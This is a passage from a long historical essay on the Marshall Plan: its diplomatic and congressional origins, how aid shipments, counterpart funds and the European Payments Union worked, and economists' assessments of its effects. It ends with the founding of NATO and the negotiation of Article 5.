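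Molotov walked out on 2 July and called the plan American economic imperialism. Poland and Czechoslovakia had shown interest in taking part but withdrew on Moscow's orders. In September Andrei Zhdanov told communist parties meeting in Poland that the Americans were planning the "enthralment of Europe" (*The International Situation*, 1947).

Washington probably did not want Molotov to accept. Bland writes that Marshall's advisers assumed the Soviets would never agree to open trade and American supervision, and offered aid to everyone so that nobody could accuse the United States of dividing Europe. Clayton, who was in London just before the talks, saw no sign that Bevin was trying to win the Soviets over, and said he had always been glad Molotov left. If Molotov had stayed, Truman would have had to ask a Republican Congress to pay for Soviet recovery a few months after asking it to resist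 Soviet expansion.

Sixteen governments began meeting in Paris on 12 July, without the Soviet bloc. Clayton insisted that their joint organisation outlive the aid, and some of the countries that needed help least said they would rather forgo the aid. When the first recommendations displeased Washington, Marshall sent Kennan to explain what Congress would accept. In September the sixteen asked for $19.1 billion over four years. They had real influence over the programme, but only within limits the United States had set.

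### The Harriman committee and the public campaign

In June 1947 Truman asked the President's Committee on Foreign Aid, a group of business executives, union leaders and academics chaired by Commerce Secretary Averell Harriman, to work out how much aid the country could afford. The committee published *European Recovery and American Aid* that November. Its members said it was "nonsense" that Americans needed to give exports away to stay prosperous. They saw inflation as the immediate danger, because the economy had no slack and every shipment of scarce goods added to the pressure on prices.

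The committee divided the American interest in European recovery into humanitarian, economic and political parts. The humanitarian interest was a moral obligation, though not an unlimited one. The economic interest was trade, including trade with countries such as Australia and Canada, which earned money in Europe and spent it in the United States. The committee wrote that the political interest "overshadows the others", because Western Europe might turn to communism if democratic governments could not supply the necessities of life.

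The committee also showed that the plan would add less to American spending than its total cost suggested. It estimated the cost at about $5.75 billion in the first year and $12 to $17 billion overall. But Britain had been drawing on its American loan at $2.6 billion a year before the run on the pound, other relief for Europe was costing about $2 billion, and the occupation of Germany would cost another billion in 1948. The committee described the new programme as a moderate increase on existing spending.

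Officials and private supporters then took the case to the public. Henry Stimson and Robert Patterson, both former secretaries of war, led a citizens' committee for the plan. Marshall spoke to the Pittsburgh Chamber of Commerce, cotton growers in Atlanta, the Federal Council of Churches and, by telephone, a farm conference in Iowa. By February 1948, according to Amy Garrett, a State Department historian, 56% of people polled viewed the plan favourably. Only 10% had approved of the British loan without qualification in June 1946, although the two polls probably asked different questions.

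### Farmers, shippers and senators

Congress met in special session in November to vote emergency money for France, Italy and Austria. On 19 December Truman sent Congress the main bill, asking for $17 billion over four years. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, under Arthur Vandenberg, heard 95 witnesses in 24 days. Marshall told the senators to expect sacrifice and little gratitude. John Foster Dulles, the Republicans' leading adviser on foreign affairs, warned that if the bill failed the country might face a Soviet dictatorship from Normandy to Dakar, and a military budget that would make the plan look like "a bag of peanuts". Another witness said that American generosity would ordinarily be reason enough to help, but that he had come to speak about military security (George C. Marshall Foundation, 2014).

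Business was divided over the plan. Garrett describes a group of large firms, including General Foods, Coca-Cola and General Electric, whose executives wanted open world markets and testified for it. Labour-intensive manufacturers and Midwestern farm interests at first preferred tariffs. Other groups wanted to sell their products through the plan. Fruit growers asked Congress to include fresh fruit, and tobacco growers said that shipping tobacco to Europe could not raise prices at home because it was in surplus. The seamen's union gained the most, because Congress required at least half of the tonnage to travel in American ships where they were available at market rates. These groups changed parts of the plan, but there is little sign that they caused it.

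The serious opposition came from Republicans who wanted a tax cut and disliked open-ended commitments abroad. Senator Robert Taft accepted aid as a defence against the Soviet Union but wanted less of it. The administration compromised by letting Congress put the programme under an independent agency headed by a businessman, and by accepting a first-year authorisation of $5.3 billion instead of a four-year sum.

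In late February 1948 communists took control of Czechoslovakia's government. The Marshall Foundation credits the coup with ending the last important opposition in Congress. On 5 March General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, cabled from Berlin that war might come with little warning, and on 10 March Jan Masaryk, the non-communist Czech foreign minister, was found dead beneath his window. The Senate passed the bill by 69 to 17 on 13 March. On 17 March Truman urged the House to hurry and asked for a return to conscription. The House approved the plan by 329 to 74 within three weeks of the Senate vote, and Truman signed it on 3 April.

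Kennan's staff had foreseen the coup and did not see it as a reason to expect war. In the State Department's *Résumé of World Situation*, written in November 1947, Kennan predicted that Moscow would have to "clamp down completely on Czechoslovakia" because the communist advance in Western Europe had stalled. He called such a step purely defensive and said the danger of war was vastly exaggerated. Marshall read most of this to the Cabinet on 7 November. The war scare therefore helps explain some of the votes in Congress, but not why the State Department had proposed the plan nine months earlier.

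### The historians' explanations

Joyce and Gabriel Kolko, revisionist historians who traced American foreign policy to the needs of capitalism, argued in *The Limits of Power* (1972) that Washington wanted to keep foreign markets open and prevent a slump. Clayton's memorandum supports their view, as does Truman's statement in June 1947 that European recovery would help American exporters. The state of the economy is harder to reconcile with it, since consumer prices rose by more than 14% in 1947 and Truman was asking Americans to eat less grain so that more could be sent abroad. Ford found the export argument only twice in 1,466 pages of Senate testimony. One of the two witnesses, the economist Calvin Hoover, who had served on Harriman's committee, mentioned it only to call it spurious.

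Ford's count is weaker evidence than he thinks, because Hoover complained that Soviet propagandists were using the argument, which gave every friendly witness a reason to avoid it. Harriman told the senators that the United States had an interest in Europe as a paying market, and his committee agreed, although Ford claims that it repudiated him. Its members denied that the country needed to give goods away to avoid a slump, but they thought that a long decline in Europe would badly damage American prosperity. They also feared that European governments would take over foreign trade and that the United States would have to copy them, endangering free enterprise at home. The Kolkos' case is much stronger on the long-term shape of the world economy than on an American depression in 1948.

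Officials did keep some of their reasons secret. In July 1947 Kennan wrote a top-secret paper on the American interest in European recovery. According to MountainRunner's blog post *Certain Aspects of the European Recovery Problem from the U.S. Standpoint* (2015), the government deliberately withheld the programme's basic operating principle from the public and from Congress. If the post is right, the hidden purpose was to remove the instability that gave communists their opportunities, which is a political motive rather than the commercial one that the Kolkos' argument would lead one to expect.

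The containment explanation fits more of the record. Melvyn Leffler, in *A Preponderance of Power* (1992), argues that American officials feared a Soviet attack less than economic misery that would bring communists to power and put Western Europe's industry at Moscow's disposal. This explains how Kennan could claim in May 1947 both that communism had not caused the crisis and that the crisis threatened American security. Benn Steil, in *The Marshall Plan* (2018), also treats the plan as a strategic response to the Soviet Union, and he dates the real start of the Cold War to Stalin's reaction to it. The plan may also have had an offensive purpose. *Containment*, a reference article from American Foreign Relations, includes Kennan among the officials who hoped that aid would draw Eastern Europe out of the Soviet orbit.

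Michael Hogan's *The Marshall Plan* (1987) describes an attempt to remake Western Europe on American lines, with a single large market in which government, business and labour cooperated to raise productivity. Nearly every planning document supports part of this account. Kennan wanted a political association, Clayton wanted a customs union, and Bohlen mentioned an economic federation within three or four years. But the Americans gave way when these aims threatened the plan. The French planner Jean Monnet persuaded Clayton that European economies were still too weak for a customs union, and Harriman's committee advised against making recipients adopt free enterprise. Hogan's account explains the conditions of the aid better than the decision to offer it.

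Alan Milward doubted there was an emergency. He argued in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984) that output was already recovering fast in most countries outside Germany, and that the dollar gap had widened because governments were buying so much American machinery. Some evidence from the time supports him. Harriman's committee noted that some European governments had tried to invest a larger share of their output than the United States did at the height of a boom, and it advised them to slow down. Bennett and Salmon's *Marshall Plan Phase 5* reports that British ministers and officials disagreed about how urgent the crisis was. Kennan thought the communist advance had stopped by November 1947, before any Marshall aid arrived, though he gave the prospect of aid some of the credit.

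The food shortage, however, was real. The committee calculated that Europeans would eat less well in 1951 than in 1938 even if the whole plan succeeded. Milward's argument is also more about what the aid achieved than why the Americans gave it. Clayton and Marshall acted on their belief that Europe was close to breaking down, whether or not it was correct.

### Would it have passed without the Soviet threat?

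There is a reasonable case that Congress would have passed the Marshall Plan without the coup in Prague. The Senate committee had approved the bill unanimously in mid-February, before the coup, and a majority of the public already seems to have favoured it. The United States was spending nearly as much on Europe under other headings. About 26 senators or 128 members of the House would have had to change their votes to defeat the bill.

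This evidence mostly shows that the plan could have passed without the coup. The Soviet threat was already a widespread concern by the start of 1948, when communist parties were strong in France and Italy. A better test of the threat's influence is how Congress treated economic proposals when the threat was weaker or irrelevant. UNRRA gave relief to both Eastern and Western Europe, largely for humanitarian reasons, and Congress insisted on closing it. The ITO offered freer trade, and Congress never voted on it. The British loan had strong business support and some help from the fear of Moscow, but the House passed it by only 219 to 155 in July 1946. Less than two years later, the House approved a programme several times as large, most of it in grants, by more than four to one. Opinion about trade had changed much less over that period.

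Without a Soviet threat, Congress would probably still have voted some money for Europe, since Americans were unlikely to watch their former allies go hungry. But it would more likely have funded relief in smaller amounts, a year at a time, than a four-year recovery programme. Taft, who voted for the final bill, had tried to cut even the first year's money to $4 billion. Congress's later decisions also suggest that the Soviet threat shaped the aid. Once the Korean War began in 1950, Garrett writes, American interest moved from economic aid to arming Europe, and Congress let the Marshall Plan end on schedule. Europe's recovery was part of the reason, but by then the Soviet threat looked military, and the money went to meet it.

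## What the Marshall Plan gave, required and achieved

The United States provided $13.3 billion under the Marshall Plan between April 1948 and June 1952, according to *The Marshall Plan*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service report. Other estimates range from $10.3 billion to $13.6 billion, depending on the end date chosen and the related aid included. More than 90% of the money was grants. Congress reserved $1 billion of the first year's money for loans and guarantees, but the agency in charge argued against lending more, because Europeans would have had to repay in dollars, which they lacked. The agency lent about $1.1 billion, at 2.5% interest for up to 35 years.

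The cost to Americans fell every year. The agency had $6.2 billion for its first fifteen months, $4.1 billion for the next year and $2.3 billion for the year after that. American output was roughly $270 billion in 1948 and had passed $300 billion by 1951, so the plan took a little under 2% of output at the start, about 1.5% in the second year and about 0.7% in the third. *The Marshall Plan* (Crafts 2011), a survey of the economic research, puts the average at a little over 1%. The United States had spent more per year on Europe between 1945 and 1947 (Ritschl, *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*), but about two-thirds of that aid had been loans, so the Marshall Plan was more generous mainly in its terms.

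The table lists the largest recipients and two smaller ones for comparison. The sums come from the Congressional Research Service and the shares of GDP from Crafts. The growth rates are calculated from the output indexes reprinted in *The Marshall Plan* (Eichengreen and Uzan, 1992).

| Recipient | Aid to June 1952 ($ million) | Average yearly aid as a share of GDP | Rise in industrial output, 1947–51 |
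|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3,190 | 1.8% | 32% |
| France | 2,714 | 2.2% | 39% |
| Italy | 1,509 | 2.3% | 54% |
| West Germany | 1,391 | 1.5% | 212% |
| Netherlands | 1,084 | 4.0% | 56% |
| Austria | 678 | 5.7% | 169% |
| Sweden | 107 | 0.4% | 21% |

The agency allocated aid largely according to each country's dollar deficit rather than its war damage. In 1947 British industrial output was 10% above its 1938 level, while West German output was about a third of its 1938 level, yet Britain received more than twice as much aid as West Germany. Britain and France together received 44% of the total, which sceptics have taken as a sign that Washington was buying political support. But dollar deficits explain at least part of the pattern, since Britain imported much of its food.

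### How a shipment worked

The agency in charge was the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), headed by Paul Hoffman, the president of the Studebaker car company. Most of the aid that it supplied reached Europe as goods. Eichengreen and Uzan mention a bicycle maker, Hede Nielsen, that needed $1,200 of ball bearings. The firm had enough kroner to pay for them but could not find any for sale in countries that accepted kroner, so the bearings came by air from the United States as an emergency order. An ordinary order of the same size would have gone through these steps:

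1. The firm applied to its government, which included the purchase in its request for aid. The ECA compared the request with its priorities and approved it.
2. The firm ordered the bearings from an American supplier through normal trade channels. The supplier received dollars from an American bank, and the ECA bore the cost.
3. The firm paid for the bearings in kroner, at the normal price.
4. The kroner went into a counterpart fund, the local currency that a government set aside to match the value of American grants.
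5. The ECA could use 5% of the fund for its own expenses and for raw materials that the United States needed. The government could spend the rest on projects that the ECA approved.

The supplier therefore received $1,200, the firm got the bearings, and the government had $1,140 worth of kroner to spend. The firm paid full price, but its country received $1,200 of imports without having to earn the dollars.

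The kroner added nothing to the country's resources, because they had already been circulating there, but they gave the government money it had not needed to print or collect in taxes. It could spend them on a power station with less risk of inflation. Using them to pay off debt to the central bank would take money out of circulation and slow price rises.

Governments used the money differently. Britain used 97% of its approved withdrawals to reduce its national debt. France put about 70% into production, especially power stations and mines. West Germany spent most on manufacturing and power, and Italy spent more on transport than on anything else. Together, the recipients had set aside about $8.6 billion by the end of 1951.

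The goods also varied by country. Over the whole plan, food, animal feed and fertiliser made up 26% of the aid, and machinery and vehicles only 12%. West Germany received 43% of its aid as food, feed and fertiliser and 3% as machinery, while for France the shares were 10% and 17%. Tobacco, whose growers had lobbied Congress, made up 8% of British aid.

One programme, costing less than half of 1% of the total, paid for American experts to advise European industry and for Europeans to study American factories. More than 6,000 managers, technicians and workers had made the trip by the end of 1951. A Senate staff member reported that a Renault took four times as many hours of labour to build as a Chevrolet.

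### What recipients had to do

Economists call the policies a recipient must adopt to receive aid conditionality. Each government signed a treaty with the United States, and the American legislation added further terms. The main conditions were these:

- Budgets and currencies. Governments promised to balance their budgets, stop inflation and set realistic exchange rates.
- Trade. They agreed to reduce barriers to one another's exports and to treat West German goods as well as those of any other country.
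- Joint planning. They had to coordinate their recovery programmes through a common organisation and give the Americans detailed economic information.
- American suppliers and ships. Besides the rule on American ships, Congress required that a quarter of the wheat arrive as flour and that farm products in surplus in the United States come from there.
- Trade with the East. The 1948 act told the ECA to withhold, where practicable, goods that a recipient would turn into exports to Eastern Europe of a kind that Washington itself banned for security reasons. A 1951 law threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

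The ECA could stop a country's aid or refuse to release its counterpart funds. It withheld aid from Greece in April 1950 and threatened to do the same to Italy. In practice, the Americans could not push the larger countries very hard. They wanted moderate governments to survive in France and Italy, where the Communist Party would probably gain if those governments failed, so they released the counterpart funds even when they disliked their policies. They needed Britain as an ally and made no serious attempt to stop the Labour government from nationalising industry. The Soviet threat, which had helped to get the plan through Congress, also helped the recipients resist its conditions.

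Eichengreen and Uzan judge that the Americans were less successful at making governments meet budget and monetary targets than at getting them to free prices and open their trade with one another. Even on trade, the Americans had to give up the customs union and early currency convertibility they had wanted, and the French and British negotiated a much looser arrangement.

### The OEEC and the European Payments Union

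In April 1948 the recipients founded the Organisation for European Economic Cooperation (OEEC), the common organisation the Americans had asked for. Each member submitted a yearly programme, and the OEEC recommended to the ECA how to divide the aid among them. As the total shrank each year, members argued over their shares until they agreed on a formula. The OEEC could only make recommendations, while Congress set the total and the ECA kept the power to approve or refuse. Unlike in UNRRA, recipients could not outvote the United States on the use of its money.

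The OEEC also organised the removal of import quotas. Its members had lifted half of their restrictions by the end of 1949, three-quarters by February 1951 and 90% by 1955. They could not have gone far without a better way to pay one another, because most currencies were still not convertible. If France sold $30 million more to Italy than it bought there, and bought $30 million more from Belgium than it sold, its trade balanced overall, but it held lire it could not spend in Belgium. Governments therefore tried to balance trade with each partner separately, so the smaller of the two flows between any pair of countries limited trade between them.

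The European Payments Union, founded in 1950, added up each member's surpluses and deficits with all the others every month. In the example France would owe nothing, Italy would owe the union $30 million, and the union would owe Belgium the same amount. Members settled their balances partly in gold or dollars and partly in credit, up to a quota based on their earlier trade with the group. The credit was most generous at first:

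- A debtor paid no gold on the first fifth of its quota. It then paid 20% in gold on the next fifth, 40% on the one after, and so on up to 80%.
- A creditor received no gold on the first fifth and half in gold on everything above that.

A country with a $100 million quota that had run up a $60 million deficit would thus have paid $12 million in gold or dollars and owed the union $48 million. A country with the same quota and a $60 million surplus would have received $20 million and lent the union $40 million. The union would have paid out $8 million more than it took in, and it needed working capital to cover such gaps. The United States supplied $350 million and later another $100 million to help the union through its early difficulties.

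The union resembled Keynes's clearing union, although his version had no automatic payments in gold. The Americans had rejected his plan, but they could support this one for a fixed sum.

The United States also made a commercial concession by letting the OEEC countries remove quotas on each other's goods while keeping many restrictions on American ones. The 1946 loan to Britain was meant to end this kind of discrimination. Ritschl describes the concession as a temporary retreat from the Bretton Woods system. The ECA even gave countries dollars to buy goods from one another that they could have bought in the United States.

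The union lasted until convertibility returned at the end of 1958, by which time trade within Europe was 2.3 times its 1950 level. Crafts reports that Eichengreen found membership had a large positive effect on trade between pairs of countries, after accounting for their size and distance apart.

### How much the aid added to growth

Industrial output in the participating countries rose by 55% between 1947 and 1951. It ended 35% above its 1938 level, beating the plan's target of 30%. Farm output ended 11% above its prewar level, short of the 15% target. These figures do not prove that the aid caused the growth. Eichengreen and Uzan point out that European industrial output grew by 15% between 1946 and 1947, before the plan, and by 16% and 14% in the next two years. Comparing countries does not show an obvious link between aid and growth either, since West Germany received fairly little aid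 for its size and grew fastest.

Milward argues that the plan's direct effect was small because the amount of aid was small. It averaged 2 to 2.5% of the recipients' income and could have paid for no more than about a fifth of their investment. Crafts estimates the largest effect that aid of this size could have had. If all of it had gone into new factories and equipment, investment would have risen by 2% of GDP. The capital stock was worth about twice GDP, so it would have grown one percentage point faster each year. Economists usually assume that 1% more capital produces about 0.35% more output, so the aid could have added at most about 0.35 percentage points to annual growth. Total output actually grew by roughly 7% a year during the plan. Most of the aid was food and raw materials, so the true effect could have been smaller.

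This calculation leaves out bottlenecks. A mill with no cotton produces nothing, however many looms it has, so a small import could have had a large effect. Eichengreen and Uzan test this for coal. Europe imported about 7% of the coal it used. If half of output depended on coal and nothing could replace it, losing those imports would have cut output by 3.5%. A more detailed calculation, based on a table of what each Italian industry bought from the others, gives 3.2%. They treat about 3% as an upper limit, because firms could have economised on coal and governments could have spent their scarce dollars on coal instead of other things. The estimate covers only coal, however. The bottleneck argument is probably strongest for West Germany, where Knut Borchardt and Christoph Buchheim found that American raw materials mattered a good deal to the cotton industry.

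Eichengreen and Uzan also compared recipients with other industrial countries, such as Canada, Japan and Australia, to see whether those that received more aid invested more, imported more or grew faster. Each dollar of aid was associated with about 36 to 40 cents of extra investment the following year and a trade deficit 12 cents larger, but had no detectable effect on government spending. Aid worth 2% of GDP therefore raised growth by about 0.3 percentage points through investment, close to the figure from Crafts's arithmetic. When they simulated all three effects together, the result was smaller, averaging less than 0.1% of GDP in the first two years.

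They then allowed aid to affect growth through channels other than investment, imports or government spending, and the estimate became about ten times larger. Austria, which received aid worth 7% of its output in 1948, grew by an extra 7 percentage points the next year. In five countries, the gain in output within a year was roughly as large as the aid.

The larger estimate is hard to interpret because it attributes to the plan any growth that was correlated with aid and that the other variables did not explain. Austria received the most aid relative to its size, but it also had one of the most depressed economies and so had a lot of room to rebound. The method can separate the effect of aid from such a rebound only as well as its control variables allow, and there were few countries to compare. The estimate makes it less likely that the plan had no effect, but it cannot show how the plan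 worked.

### Whether the conditions mattered more than the money

Eichengreen and Uzan think the plan worked mainly by restoring confidence in money and markets. In their account, price controls and fear of inflation had caused the breakdown in trade that Clayton described, with firms as well as farmers holding on to their goods. In France and Italy, food prices rose relative to other prices during the shortages and fell after the plan was announced, although there was little news about the harvest. Italian firms added to their stocks in 1946 and 1947 and ran them down in 1948.

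Governments knew the remedy was to free prices and balance their budgets, but that required someone to accept a loss. Unions wanted taxes on wealth, and property owners wanted cuts in social spending. Each side had a reason to hold out and hope the other would give in first. Aid made it easier to settle by reducing the loss they had to share. If the competing claims added up to 105% of national income, aid worth 2.5% of that income would have halved the sacrifice needed.

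This explanation is plausible, but the dates do not fully fit it. Eichengreen and Uzan link the announcement of the plan to the departure of Communist ministers from the French and Italian governments. Both governments had dropped those ministers in May 1947, before Marshall spoke at Harvard. The prospect of aid could have helped the new coalitions survive and hold down wages, but it did not create them.

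J. Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen went further in 1993 and called the plan history's most successful structural adjustment programme, meaning aid given in return for market reforms. They argued that its conditions pushed Europe towards stable money, freer prices and open trade, and that it helped unions and employers agree that workers would accept modest wages and firms would invest the profits. If they are right, the plan's long-run effect was much larger than the direct effect of the aid.

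It is hard to know what Europe would have done without the plan. Crafts notes that Sweden developed its system of wage bargaining without the plan's help, and that in Italy a plentiful supply of workers kept wages down. Spain was not part of the plan and liberalised its trade only in 1959, but its income per person then grew almost one percentage point a year faster. This suggests that exclusion delayed the benefits of open trade rather than preventing them. Crafts's survey includes an estimate that European integration had raised incomes by nearly 20% by the mid-1970s. The plan accounts for only the part of that gain that came from starting integration earlier, and no one has measured that part well.

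Later aid to developing countries has not, on average, raised their growth. Crafts thinks the Marshall Plan did better because Western Europe already had capable governments, educated workers and experience of market economies. Its success is therefore weak evidence that similar sums would work elsewhere.

Ritschl offers a different reading, centred on Germany. Before the war Germany had supplied its neighbours with coal, steel and machinery. After 1945 the occupying powers restricted its industry, and Europe had to buy these goods from the United States with dollars it did not have. The cheapest solution for Washington was to let Germany produce again, but France and others feared this. According to Ritschl, the Americans used Marshall aid to make the neighbours accept German recovery, free trade within Europe and a freeze on their claims for war debts and reparations. He sees the aid itself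 as only the outward form of this settlement. He doubts that the plan's raw materials or investment changed the level the economy eventually reached, though they may have got it there sooner.

On this view, West Germany's modest receipts are a poor measure of how much it benefited, because it also gained from the aid that France and the Netherlands received in return for their consent. The argument relies mainly on diplomatic records, which show that the Americans put strong pressure on France but cannot show how much of German growth resulted from that pressure.

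### Italian firms and provinces

More recent studies avoid comparing whole countries, which differ in too many ways. Michela Giorcelli, in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019), studied about 6,000 Italian firms eligible for a 1950s productivity programme that grew out of the Marshall Plan. The programme offered managers training trips to the United States and gave firms modern American machines. An unexpected budget cut kept many eligible firms from taking part, so Giorcelli could compare them with similar firms that received help. Firms whose managers made the trip survived longer than the others and had higher sales, employment and productivity for at least fifteen years. Firms that received machines also did better at first, but their advantage faded.

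This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than anything available for whole countries, but it covers only a small part of the aid. Some of the successful firms' extra sales may have come from competitors, and the result may not apply elsewhere. In Britain, a study that Crafts co-wrote found that sectors covered by reports from a joint Anglo-American productivity council grew no faster than others. He blames strong unions that resisted new methods and weak competition that let inefficient firms survive. Some officials involved in the programme claimed that productivity commonly rose by 25 to 50% after a study tour, but they had no comparison group.

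Nicola Bianchi and Michela Giorcelli, in *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (2023), compared Italian provinces that received larger and smaller grants for rebuilding roads, railways and other public works. Farm output rose more in the provinces that could modernise more of their infrastructure, especially for perishable crops, which need good transport. These provinces also bought more labour-saving machinery and gained more industrial firms and workers. Because the study compares provinces, it cannot measure the effects of changes common to all of them, such as the end of inflation. It also cannot show how much of the growth moved from one province to another.

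### What the United States got back

Recipients spent about 70% of their ECA dollars in the United States. This helped American farmers, manufacturers and shipping lines, but it was not a return for the country as a whole, because American taxpayers paid for the goods and Europeans used them. The direct returns were small. The ECA committed about $160 million of counterpart funds to its expenses in Europe and to raw materials, including nickel in New Caledonia and bauxite in Jamaica, so some of the return came from Europe's colonies.

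America's commercial gains were indirect and came later, as American investment in Europe grew and a prosperous Europe became a better customer. In the short run, the plan worked against American exporters because it aimed to make Europe less dependent on American goods. Europe's gold and dollar deficit fell from over $8 billion in 1947 to $4.5 billion in 1949 and had roughly disappeared by the first half of 1953. The ECA also helped to create competitors, and of all the aid, its funding for steel mills came closest to power-sharing. By the end of 1949 it had authorised more than $167 million for European mills, most of them using a modern rolling process that few European plants had used before. It also helped rebuild European merchant fleets. European steel output reached 60 million tons in 1951, 5 million more than the recipients had planned. Congressional staff warned that American industry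 would have to adjust to the competition.

Washington probably valued the political returns most. Communist strength in Western Europe fell by almost a third between 1946 and 1951, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Hoffman believed that the plan had made NATO possible. It is unclear how much of the decline the plan caused. The journalist Theodore White wrote in 1953 that recovery had done little to weaken communist loyalty among the poorest workers. But Kennan thought that the plan had achieved four-fifths of its psychological effect before the first supplies arrived. If he was right, much of the political benefit depended on recipients believing the promise of aid.

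In the Marshall Foundation's *Analyzing the Marshall Plan*, Barry Machado quotes the economist Charles Kindleberger, who helped plan the programme and concluded that it was necessary but not sufficient for Europe's recovery. The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that Western Europe would probably have recovered without the plan, but more slowly, with more hardship and with a greater risk that its governments would fail. Europeans gained more economically than Americans did. The United States spent a little over 1% of its output over about three years and gained stable allies and, in time, richer trading partners, so even a modest political return would have justified the cost.

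## NATO and the American security guarantee

Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty in Washington on 4 April 1949. Unlike the Marshall Plan, the treaty had no end date and no budget that Congress voted each year. It committed the United States to help defend Canada and ten European countries, and no member could leave for twenty years. According to the U.S. Navy's history of the alliance, the United States had last made a peacetime military alliance with a European power before 1800.

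In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson signed a smaller commitment, a treaty promising to help France if Germany attacked it again, but the Senate never voted on it. France still feared Germany in 1949, so that fear alone cannot explain why the senators agreed to the North Atlantic Treaty.

### The European requests

Ernest Bevin, who had organised Europe's reply to Marshall, also made the first move on defence. In January 1948, after talks with Moscow over Germany had broken down, he proposed a union of Western European states and hoped for American backing. Theodore Achilles, who ran the State Department's Western European division, recalled that American officials wanted the Europeans to go first, in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections.

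On 17 March Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Brussels Treaty, which bound them to defend one another for fifty years. Bevin knew that their combined forces could not stop the Soviet army. Days earlier Norway had reported that it expected Moscow to demand a treaty, and he had used the news to press Marshall for a wider Atlantic pact.

The State Department worked out its answer with Vandenberg, who still chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. His resolution of June 1948 favoured American association, "by constitutional process", with regional defence arrangements based on self-help and mutual aid. It passed the Senate by 64 to 6, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which says the phrase about constitutional process assured senators that they, not the president, would have the final say. The resolution was not binding, but it showed the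 administration what kind of treaty could pass. Two weeks later the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin, and in July the United States and Canada began negotiating with the Brussels powers.

### How much Article 5 commits

By Christmas the negotiators had a draft, which the State Department later printed in its diplomatic records as the *Report of the International Working Group to the Ambassadors' Committee* (1948). Its Article 5 treated an armed attack on one member as an attack on all and required each of the others to help by taking "forthwith such military or other action" as "may be necessary" to restore security. This set an objective standard, so if restoring security took an army, a member that sent only nonmilitary aid would have broken the treaty.

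Dean Acheson, who became secretary of state in January 1949, showed revised texts to Vandenberg and to Tom Connally, the Democrat who now chaired the committee. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) for 5 February records that Vandenberg wanted to remove "forthwith", "military" and "as may be necessary". The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Connally feared that the treaty would do so automatically. On 14 February, according to another State Department record, both men insisted that the treaty must create no obligation to fight, "moral or otherwise". Connally also doubted that it should call an attack on one member an attack on all, and suggested letting each country do what it deemed necessary.

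Without any mention of force, however, the promise might not have deterred anyone. Three days later, according to Acheson's (1949) *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, President Truman chose a draft that included the use of armed force and offered to telephone Connally himself. The final text is a compromise. In the version that NATO publishes, each member will take forthwith "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Vandenberg lost on "forthwith", but the senators won the main point, because each government decides for itself what is necessary. Under another article, members will carry out the treaty according to their own constitutional processes.

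Article 5 obliges each member to treat an attack on another as an attack on itself and to respond promptly, but it does not require any member to declare war or send troops. France wanted the treaty to cover its North African territories, and the Americans and Canadians did not. In the end it covered members' territory in Europe and North America, France's Algerian departments and the North Atlantic islands, but no other colonies.

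The Senate approved the treaty by 82 votes to 13 on 21 July 1949, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Robert Taft, who voted against it, said in his *Speech on the North Atlantic Treaty* that he wanted Moscow to know an attack on Western Europe would mean war with the United States. He preferred to deliver that message through a presidential warning like the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, which told European powers to stay out of the Americas. Such a warning would have required no treaty and no arms for other countries. It might have been enough if containing the Soviet Union had been the only aim, but the administration also wanted the Europeans to rearm and cooperate with one another, which a warning to Moscow could not achieve.

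### Arms and troops

Within days of signing the North Atlantic Treaty, the Brussels powers, Denmark, Norway and Italy asked Washington for military aid. Article 3 committed members to "mutual aid", and Time reported that Acheson told senators they could decide the amount of aid but could not consistently approve the treaty and then reject the principle of aid. He put the European programme at $1.13 billion, a sixth or a seventh of what the allies would spend on their own defence. In August the House voted to halve the money, but Congress restored most of it after Truman announced in September that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

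The Senate's 1949 vote for the treaty did not settle the most expensive part of the guarantee, which was stationing American troops in Europe. When a senator asked that year whether the treaty would mean sending large numbers of troops, Acheson said no. North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 changed the administration's mind, because officials feared a similar attack on divided Germany. That December the allies asked for General Dwight Eisenhower as their supreme commander, and Truman prepared to add four divisions to the occupation forces already in Germany. After three months of argument, *US-Senate resolution 99* (1951) approved Eisenhower's appointment and the four divisions, but asked the president to consult the Senate's committees before sending more.

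### Reassuring France about Germany

Acheson had given Connally and Vandenberg a second reason for the treaty in February 1949. The Western allies were about to relax their control over West Germany and withdraw some of their occupation troops. He doubted that France would ever accept this without an American guarantee "against Germany as well as the Soviet Union". Washington still needed French consent to German recovery, as it had under the Marshall Plan.

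The problem became harder in September 1950, when Washington proposed that West Germany rearm. France responded with a plan for a European army in which German soldiers would serve without a German general staff. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned in December 1953 that if the plan failed, the United States would have to make an "agonizing reappraisal" of its policy. The French National Assembly rejected the plan anyway in August 1954. West Germany entered NATO the next year after promising not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons, and Britain promised to keep forces on the continent. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of the North Atlantic Treaty and Subsequent Accessions* records a Senate vote of 76 to 2 for admitting West Germany.

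American leaders had not meant the troops to stay. Eisenhower wrote in 1951 that the project would have failed if they were still there in ten years. Byun (2024) traces how the plans to leave failed. Washington wanted the Europeans to build up their own forces so that American troops could go home, but those forces would have included a German army. A country that sees a former enemy rearming may be tempted to stop it by force while it still can. Allies who fear being drawn into such a war have reason to obstruct the rearmament and keep the Americans in place. France's behaviour fits this explanation well, although the Soviet army was also a good reason to want Americans nearby.

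So the alliance had at least two purposes. Foot (1984) similarly concludes in *The American Origins of NATO* that the perceived Soviet challenge was necessary for American membership but does not adequately explain it. The failure of Wilson's treaty supports the claim that the Soviet challenge was necessary, since the Senate did not act when Germany was the only danger.

### Who pays for a shared defence

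Acheson had promised that the allies would bear most of the cost of their defence, but Americans still complained that they paid too much. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explained the large American share without appealing to generosity. Deterrence is a public good, which protects every member whether or not it has paid, and protecting an extra member costs little. Once NATO defended France and Germany, for example, defending Belgium against a Soviet attack cost almost nothing more.

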